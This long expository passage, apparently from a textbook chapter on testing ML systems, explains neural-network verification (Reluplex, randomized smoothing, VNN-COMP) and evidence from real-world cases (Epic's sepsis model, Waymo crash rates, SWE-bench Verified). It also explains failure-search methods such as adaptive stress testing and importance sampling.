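*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, since it could not confirm a true claim about a network with two neurons. Given enough time, branch and bound can be sound and complete for ReLU networks, because the network is linear once the verifier has fixed every ReLU as active or inactive.

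Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound but proves nothing. Szász and colleagues point out that a program is complete if it searches for a counterexample and answers "true" whenever it finds none, but that answer is only a test result, not a proof.

### The cost of a complete answer

A network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs in one ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a property is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Checking a proposed counterexample only requires running the network on it.

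For the other half of the proof, they showed that a network can encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and let *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ be the three entries of a clause, with "not *c*" computed as 1 − *c*. One ReLU then computes

1 − max(0, 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃),

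which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. A final neuron adds up the results for all the clauses. Its value can reach the number of clauses only if some choice of values satisfies every one of them. (Further ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that always finished in time polynomial in the size of the network would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and nobody has a method that does so.

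This result concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It lets some ReLU equations be violated temporarily and repairs them one at a time, splitting on a ReLU only after five repairs have failed to settle it. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

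Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours of computing. Another property sets an upper limit on the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about four and a half days and timed out on the other 4.

It also found counterexamples. Engineers had noticed in simulations that one network disagreed with the original lookup table. A counterexample confirmed this, and they planned to retrain the network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is distant and slow, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. People then judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. By that judgement, the defect was in the specification, not the networks.

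The same program can measure how robust a network is at a given input. For one input, Katz and colleagues found a counterexample within a distance of δ = 0.05 and proved that none exists within δ = 0.025, so the largest safe distance lies between the two. They could prove global robustness, which covers all inputs, only for small networks.

### Randomized smoothing

Another approach is to build a new classifier that is easier to certify. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier *g* from any classifier *f*. To classify a picture, *g* adds random Gaussian noise to it many times, runs *f* on each noisy copy, and returns the class that *f* outputs most often.

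Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose that *f* returns the winning class with probability at least *p*_A and any other class with probability at most *p*_B. Then *g* gives the same answer for every change to the picture smaller than

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 nine times in ten. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

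Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and *f* outputs "pedestrian" for 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies. With 99.9 percent confidence, the true probability is at least 0.90, which leaves at most 0.10 for any other class. The certified radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. On the usual scale of 255 brightness levels, an attacker could stay within this radius by changing one value by 163 levels or a hundred values by 16 levels each, and *g* would still output "pedestrian".

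The formula follows from a worst-case argument. Changing the picture by δ shifts the centre of the noisy copies by the same amount. For two classes, Cohen and colleagues found the *f* whose winning class would lose the most votes from that shift. Even for that *f*, the winning class still has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). The argument does not depend on the layers inside *f*, so it applies to a network of any size.

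The guarantee applies to *g*, however, and *f* may still be fragile. There is also a small chance that the guarantee is wrong, because the probabilities are estimated from a sample. Certifying one picture in the example takes 10,000 runs of the network, so a car that takes twenty pictures a second would need 200,000 runs a second.

Smoothing also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier labeled 67 percent of pictures correctly, and Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49 percent of all pictures. At a radius of 3.0, their best classifier had a certified accuracy of 12 percent. That classifier used heavier noise, which reduced its ordinary accuracy to 44 percent.

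### What current verifiers can prove

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 25 sets of problems. These appear to be the latest full results in print. The organisers planned to present the next results in Lisbon in July 2026, according to *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026).

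The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It performed as follows on six of the sets.

| Problem set | Parameters in the network | Proved | Counterexample found | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 100% |
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 100% |
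| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100, very small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |

Some of the ACAS Xu problems originally took days or never finished, but in 2025 three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers in the competition, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change. Transformers also contain operations that, unlike a ReLU, do not split into two linear cases. The competition's transformers had only two or three layers and classified about 60 percent of ordinary pictures correctly.

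Some of the problem sets are samples of hard cases, so the solved shares are not estimates of how often these networks are robust. For the two photograph sets below VGG16 in the table, the proposers removed problems that a simple bound could prove. For the transformers, they also removed most of the problems for which an attack could find a counterexample.

One set of problems resembles the pedestrian detector and uses a reduced version of YOLO, a well-known object detector, on pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. For every permitted change to the picture, the detector must still report the same object in at least one rectangle. α,β-CROWN proved this for 61 of 72 problems. This requirement is modest, since a detector could meet it while also reporting several objects that are not there.

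The competition also shows the risk of treating a failed search as a proof. SobolBox samples points from *X*, refines the most extreme ones and reports a property as true if it finds no violation. Its developer calls such answers high-confidence but unsound. On the sentence filters, SobolBox reported 795 of 1,080 properties as true, whereas α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 and found only 433 to be true. Goodfellow and Papernot's distinction explains the gap, because sampling gave SobolBox only a lower bound on the number of violations.

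### Language models

The sentence filters are the part of the competition closest to language models. One recognises questions such as "Am I talking to a robot?", because European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The verifier proves that the small network gives the right answer for every list inside a box drawn around the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. The proof does not cover the language model, so the list for a new rewording may fall outside the box.

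Proving properties of the language model itself is much harder. Its attention layers use softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each weight depends on every score, so the verifier has to bound the weights jointly. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) both address this step.

*BEAVER* (2025) notes that researchers generally consider sound verification of large language models infeasible because of their size. It addresses the narrower question of how likely a model is to satisfy a given property when it answers one prompt. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. BEAVER builds a tree of possible answers and multiplies the probabilities along each branch. A separate program checks whether an answer has the property.

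Suppose that, after some exploration, the answers known to satisfy the property have a total probability of 0.82 and those known to violate it total 0.05. The remaining 0.13 belongs to answers BEAVER has not finished exploring. The probability of a satisfactory answer is then between 0.82 and 0.95. More exploration can only narrow this range, so the user can stop at any time and still have a valid result.

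*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also aims to bound a probability. Such a bound is far more informative than a handful of sampled answers, especially when violations are rare. But BEAVER's result covers one prompt, so *X* contains a single input, and the calculation must be repeated if the user rewords the question.

### What a proof leaves open

Most verifiers model a network as computing with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, where the computer cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly and rounds it down to 2²⁴. The order of operations also affects the result, and a graphics processor that adds numbers in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

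Rounding hardly matters for the small network above, because the output is always at least 0.1 and rounding would change it by about a ten-millionth. The danger is greater when the margin is tiny or when someone deliberately exploits the rounding. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims and constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

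Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the computer that runs them. A simple version could compute 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and use the result as a switch. In exact arithmetic the result is 1, and the network classifies pictures normally. In single precision, rounding makes the result 0, and the network swaps the classes. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would therefore find the network robust, even though the network would misclassify most pictures on a single-precision device. Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested gave wrong results on networks of this kind.

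They argue that running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round. The verifier has to model the device's number format and order of operations. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, as one way to make this practical. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for floating-point numbers.

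The verifier may also have bugs. The 2025 competition included 50 problems in which the proposers had hidden a counterexample, so any reported proof was false. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported proofs for 12 of them, and CORA reported proofs for 18. Both tools earned points for these false proofs under the stricter of two scoring rules. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed the problems.

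Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a bare claim that the property holds gives a reader nothing to check. Kaulen and colleagues therefore want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check. In 2025, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, so the second scoring rule allowed a tolerance of one millionth. On CIFAR-100, a tool called NNV claimed 190 proofs out of 200. It came first under the strict rule but last under the tolerant one, because 19 of those claims then counted as wrong.

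The verified network may also differ from the one in the product. To make verification possible, the YOLO problems use a much smaller network in place of most of the detector, and the transformer problems use models with a changed method of scaling numbers in their layers. A proof about a simplified network does not carry over to the original, and a proof about any network does not cover the software around it. For example, a provably robust detector can still miss people if the car's software supplies colours in the wrong order.

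The ACAS Xu proofs have the same gap. They cover a network's advice in one situation at a time, and don't show whether an aircraft that follows the advice from moment to moment avoids a collision. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work.

Finally, a proof covers only the inputs in *X*. If *x*₁ is 0.9 and *x*₂ is 0.4, the small network's output is −0.5, but the proof is still correct because 0.9 is not a permitted value of *x*₁. Goodfellow and Papernot raise this objection to local robustness. Nobody can list every picture that a model will be given, so proofs around 10,000 test pictures don't cover the next one. The region around each picture is also small and somewhat arbitrary, chosen because people agree that every picture in it should have the same label.

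Some problems in the competition use physically meaningful changes, such as camera movement. One set uses pictures of indoor scenes and tests whether a network's answer stays the same after a small shift or rotation of the camera. α,β-CROWN decided 99 of these 100 problems. But the shifts were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a network can handle a camera being moved from a car's windscreen to its bumper.

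Another way to widen *X* is to describe pictures by a few meaningful numbers. In one set of problems, a generator network takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of the view from the car behind. A second network estimates the distance from that picture. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. Three tools solved all 21 problems, although the largest combined network has 68 million parameters. Each proof covers a continuous range of distances and surroundings, but only as the generator depicts them, and a real road may contain things it never produces.

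## Validation: evidence from real-world cases

To find out how a finished car will behave on real roads, engineers need to test the whole car rather than the network inside it. They need cases from the operational domain, the range of conditions the system is intended for, and they need to record outcomes that matter to users.

### What makes evidence count

Waymo's driverless taxis, which run in several American cities, have a limited operational domain. They stayed off freeways until at least the end of 2024, and Waymo acknowledges that its cities get no appreciable snow. Its crash record is therefore good evidence of how the cars perform on city streets in Phoenix, but it provides no evidence of how they would perform on a freeway in heavy snow.

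Developers often rely on a held-out test set, which usually comes from the same cameras, streets and labellers as the training data. If all the pictures were taken in one summer, a high score shows that the network can handle other pictures from that summer, but not how well it would perform under distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data it receives in use.

Kästner describes an imaginary start-up in which a researcher sells transcripts from her speech-recognition models, which beat the best published ones on test data. Her customers' recordings are noisier than the benchmark's. One customer finds that the models transcribed some medical diagnoses wrongly with high confidence, and another complains that transcripts of speakers of African American vernacular are barely intelligible. Customers also lose patience if a transcript takes more than 15 minutes, and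 accuracy scores don't measure speed. The company cannot tell how well its product works unless somebody complains.

For the pedestrian detector, the outcomes that matter are whether the car hits anyone and whether it brakes unnecessarily. Both depend on the tracking program and the brakes as well as the network. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a complete driving system, the open-source Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous situations. A simulator and a track only approximate the operational domain, but with a crash rate so far above the human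 average, the system was almost certainly not ready for public roads.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system gets through *n* cases without a failure. If it fails on each case with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Because 1 − *p* is never more than e⁻ᵖ, this chance is at most e⁻ᵖⁿ, which is no more than α once

*n* ≥ ln(1/α)/*p*.

With α = 0.05, a system whose failure rate is *p* or higher would complete a run of this length without a failure at most one time in twenty. Engineers who observe such a run can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *p*. Since ln(20) is about 3, they need about 3/*p* cases, which gives the 3,000 pictures in the earlier example with an error rate of 0.1 percent. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 independent cases without a failure.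 If one failure occurs, they need about 47,400 cases in total to make the same claim.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

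This claim requires the fewest miles of driving of any that Kalra and Paddock considered. The table gives the miles each claim requires at 95 percent confidence, and its headings give the human rates per 100 million miles.

| Claim | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after a record with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
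| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row depends on the number of failures. An estimate within 20 percent requires about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, of them, and 96 deaths at the human rate take 8.8 billion miles. For the third row, let λ₀ be the human rate and λ the car's true rate. The required mileage is

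*n* = λ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ))².

The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 percent, and 0.842 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Because the gap between the rates is squared in the denominator, small improvements take far more miles to demonstrate than large ones. If the cars were only 5 percent safer than human drivers, the study would need 215 billion miles. If they were 50 percent safer, the same formula gives about 1.1 billion.

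Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish their cars' safety by test-driving them before release. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly the figure in the first cell of the table. But they drove most of those miles as a public taxi service, so most of the evidence came after release.

### What the bound assumes

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Successive pictures of one person are not, so 30,000 pictures of 300 people count as much closer to 300 cases than to 30,000. With 300 cases, the bound is 1 percent, which is a hundred times weaker. Cars in a fleet are not independent either, because they run the same software. If fog triggers a fault, many cars may fail on the same morning after months of driving without a failure.

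It also assumes that the system does not change. Strictly, the count returns to zero whenever the developers retrain the network or move its camera. If they argue that an update is too small to matter, the claim depends on that argument as well as on the miles.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about an autonomous car except its mileage. He points out that nobody would build such a car without taking precautions that give some confidence in it before it is driven. He and his colleagues therefore calculate how much the driving adds to that confidence, and their later work allows for changes in the car or its use.

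A simplified example shows how much engineers' confidence before a test affects their confidence after it. Suppose they believe that a system fails either once in a million cases or once in 10,000, and they then observe 30,000 cases without a failure. If they were 90 percent confident in the lower rate before the test, Bayes' rule raises their confidence to 99.4 percent. An initial confidence of 50 percent rises to 95 percent, and one of 10 percent rises to only 68 percent. The contributor accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

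The last assumption is that the test cases represent the conditions of use in the right proportions. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 people in a test with no misses carried umbrellas. The test shows only that the miss rate for people with umbrellas is below 1 percent. If the car maker sells the car in a rainier city, where a fifth of pedestrians carry umbrellas, the overall miss rate could be as high as 20 in 10,000 even if the detector never misses anyone else. The original bound of 1 in 10,000 was correct for the original mix of people but does not apply to the new city.

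### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis model from Epic, an American company that sells software for patient records, is one of the best-known cases of a product that did worse in use than its developer had reported. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model regularly scored each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. It was a form of logistic regression, which is much simpler than a deep network but also learns its weights from data. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

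In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. "External" means the patients came from outside the developer's data. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, about 7 percent.

Wong and colleagues first measured how well Epic's sepsis scores ranked patients. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic reported between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents, whereas Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

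At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 percent of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so about seven in eight were false alarms. The model would have missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis.

Even the 843 correct alerts overstate the benefit, because doctors had already begun treating most of those patients promptly. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received prompt antibiotics. That count is a much better measure of the model's usefulness to a hospital than the AUC, since an alert helps only if it changes what someone does. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether alerts saved lives, which would require comparing similar patients treated with and without alerts.

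The study covered only one health system, and Epic objected that it had left out the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. But if a model needs tuning at each hospital, results from the developer's three health systems cannot validate it for a fourth. In 2022 Epic revised the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

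Later work at Michigan helped explain how the same model could look good or bad. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) tested the model using scores up to different points in a patient's stay. With scores from the whole stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time. With only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test when sepsis is suspected, the figure fell to 53 percent. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

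### Waymo's road record

Waymo's record comes much closer to the ideal because it covers whole cars, real streets and injuries. The latest comparison in a journal appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work with Waymo, compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with rates for human drivers, which they calculated from police crash reports and state mileage data. Of the eleven crash types they compared, collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction, with 96 percent fewer injury crashes for Waymo's cars.

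Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare, mainly because the two sets of records cover different crashes. The US road-safety regulator required operators of driverless cars to report even slight contacts, whereas records for human drivers include only crashes reported to the police. The regulator estimates that drivers do not report 60 percent of crashes that only damage property and 32 percent of those that injure someone.

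In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the operators' written accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which raises Waymo's crash rate. That gave Waymo 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent.

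| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin row is based on two crashes in just over half a million miles. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from one-eighth to nearly four times the human rate.

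Waymo's own figures, which run to June 2026, show larger reductions. Waymo reports that over 271.3 million miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58).

These percentages depend heavily on the choice of human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo raises its benchmark by a factor of about 1.5 to allow for unreported crashes. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most, and dense districts have more crashes. This weighting is reasonable, since a taxi downtown should not be judged against conditions in the suburbs, but it makes the size of the reduction depend partly on a statistical model. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is well below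 the human rate in both sources, so the direction of the result does not depend on that model.

Empty cars also affect the comparison. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was in the Waymo car, so fewer people could get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated this effect for driverless cars from all operators. Among fairly severe crashes, 28 percent of those involving a driverless car injured someone, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. The share rose to 44 percent when Jang counted only driverless cars with people in them. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 percent of the apparent gap in severity.

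A count of crashes that required towing would make driverless cars look worse than they are, because operators send a tow truck whenever a car cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

Most operators of driverless cars do not publish their mileage, which makes it impossible to calculate their crash rates. Jang instead compared the mix of crash types and found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. This comparison cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often overall than human drivers.

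Jang used a language model to classify the written accounts, so the model also needed checking. In a metamorphic test, he made small edits to 50 accounts and checked whether the model's judgement of reportability responded as it should. Adding an injury or another stated reason to call the police raised the rating in at least 94 percent of cases. But irrelevant edits, such as changing the operator's name, altered the rating about 18 percent of the time.

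Waymo's cars have crashed much less often than the average human driver on the streets where they operate. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it does not by itself make a car safe. They also limit their result to Waymo. A car from Cruise, a rival operator, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the company stopped driverless operation in October 2023.

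Waymo calls its record "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case, a structured argument supported by test results, to decide whether to release new software. Because the record pools many software versions, it is better evidence about how the company builds and releases cars than about the next software update.

### Benchmarks as instruments

Developers of language models often rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences and offers a checklist for designing better benchmarks. It warns that benchmarks can mislead researchers and policymakers when the tasks are only weakly linked to the ability they are supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026)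 addresses how to measure construct validity numerically.

SWE-bench Verified shows how a carefully made benchmark can lose its validity. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault and must write a repair. Hidden tests then check that the repair works and breaks nothing else. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones.

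OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The company had audited 138 problems that one of its models, o3, failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that is not in the problem description. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.

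OpenAI chose these problems because they were hard, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of all 500, well above the error rate of 5 to 10 percent that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had estimated. A model that could not pass any of those 82 would score at most 83.6 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left very little room for a better model to score higher.

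The other problem was that models had been trained on the answers. The projects are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one problem and its repair when given only the problem's identification number. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the later history of each project so that models cannot look up the repair, but neither measure removes what a model has learned in training.

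Faulty tests lower the score by rejecting good repairs, while exposure to the answers raises it. These two defects also interact, because a model that has memorized the original repair may supply details that the tests require but the problem description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the problem did not explicitly require, along with the software version that had introduced it. A higher score could therefore mean that a model is better at programming or that it recalls more of the original repairs.

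The score also depends on the software around the model. When Epoch AI upgraded its tools, test environments and text-length limits in February 2026, the models it re-tested scored significantly higher. Therefore, a company that wants to know how a coding assistant will perform has to test it with the tools its programmers will use.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its checks found fewer and milder signs that models had already seen the problems. Private problems and better tests can correct these defects, but they do not show whether the tasks represent the work people want done. For example, a patch can pass every test and still be so hard to read that the project's maintainers would reject it.

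## Searching for failure cases

Random testing finds rare failures slowly because the system handles nearly every randomly drawn case well. Engineers can instead run the system in a simulator and use a program to search for weather, traffic and pedestrian movements that make it fail. The program usually treats the system as a black box, supplying inputs and observing the results without analysing the network's weights. This search cannot prove that no failures exist, but it works for whole cars and for networks far too large for a verifier.

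### Three tasks

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Let *x* be a disturbance trajectory, the sequence of environmental events in one run, such as a pedestrian's steps and camera noise, and let *p*(*x*) be its probability in real use.

Falsification means finding any *x* that makes the system violate a stated property. For the pedestrian detector, this might be a man in a white raincoat crossing in front of a white lorry. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failing *x* with the highest *p*(*x*), which might be a woman under an umbrella in ordinary rain. Failure-probability estimation means computing the total probability of every failing *x*.

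The property has to forbid some bad event, such as a collision, so that a single run can show a violation. A finite run can't show that a car violated a requirement to eventually reach its destination, because the car might have arrived later.

Corso and colleagues call all three tasks "safety validation", because engineers test full-scale prototypes in simulated conditions of use. But a search for violations of a written property is also verification by test. It is evidence for validation only to the extent that the simulated conditions resemble real ones.

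### Guided search

A program can find failures much more effectively if it guides its search by how close each run came to failure, rather than drawing disturbances at random. Engineers therefore define a cost function, such as the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. A run with a gap of 0.4 metres and a run with a gap of 6 metres both pass, but the first is a better starting point for further search.

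Simulated annealing is one of the simplest ways to use the cost. The program starts with a random scenario and changes it slightly, for example by making the pedestrian step off the kerb half a second later. If the car now hits the pedestrian, the search ends. If the gap between them has shrunk, the program continues from the new scenario. If the gap has grown by Δ metres, the program still accepts the change with probability e^(−βΔ), where a larger β makes acceptance less likely. With β = 2, it accepts a change that widens the gap by half a metre 37 percent of the time. Accepting some of these changes helps the program escape from scenarios where no small change narrows the gap.

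Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators. The program fits a cheap statistical model to the costs it has seen so far, and uses the model to choose the most informative scenario to run next. (Searches for tiny changes to a picture that make a network err are also optimisation, but usually with access to the weights.)

These methods choose a whole sequence of disturbances at once. If there are 10 possible disturbances at each of 20 time steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. Reinforcement learning makes the search easier by training an agent to choose one disturbance at a time, based on the current positions of the car and the pedestrian.

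In a version called adaptive stress testing, the agent's reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the agent maximizes its total reward by finding the most likely failure. For example, a crash that needs ten events of probability 0.5 gives a total reward of −6.9, while one that needs a single event of probability 1 in 10,000 gives −9.2, so the agent should prefer the first.

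The agent does not always need to see the positions. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* describes a search for failures of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The agent controlled only the seed of the simulator's random-number generator. A company can use this method to let outsiders test its system without showing them how it works.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that falsification searches tend to converge on one failure, such as the most likely or most severe, and leave the others unexplored. This is a drawback when the goal is to repair the system.

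### Importance sampling

Suppose 0.1 percent of driving happens in rain at dusk, and the detector fails in 20 percent of those cases and never fails otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. An engineer who tests it on 5,000 random cases expects one failure but has a 37 percent chance of seeing none.

Now suppose the engineer draws dusk rain half the time. About 2,500 of the 5,000 runs take place in dusk rain, and the detector fails in about 500 of them. That is 10 percent of all runs, but the rate is this high only because the engineer made dusk rain 500 times as common as it really is. To correct for this, the engineer weights each failure by the real probability of dusk rain divided by its probability in the test, which is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated failure rate is then 500 × 0.002/5,000, which is again 1 in 5,000.

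This method is called importance sampling. If *q*(*x*) is the probability of drawing *x* in the test, the general formula is

*P̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*),

where the sum includes only the runs that failed and *N* counts all the runs. In the example, the standard error of the estimate is about 4 percent of its value. Random sampling would need about 2.8 million runs to match that.

The ideal *q* would draw only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities, and the estimate would then have no random error. But as Corso and colleagues explain, constructing this *q* requires the failure probability that the engineer is trying to find. In practice, algorithms first search for failures and then use them to approximate the ideal *q*.

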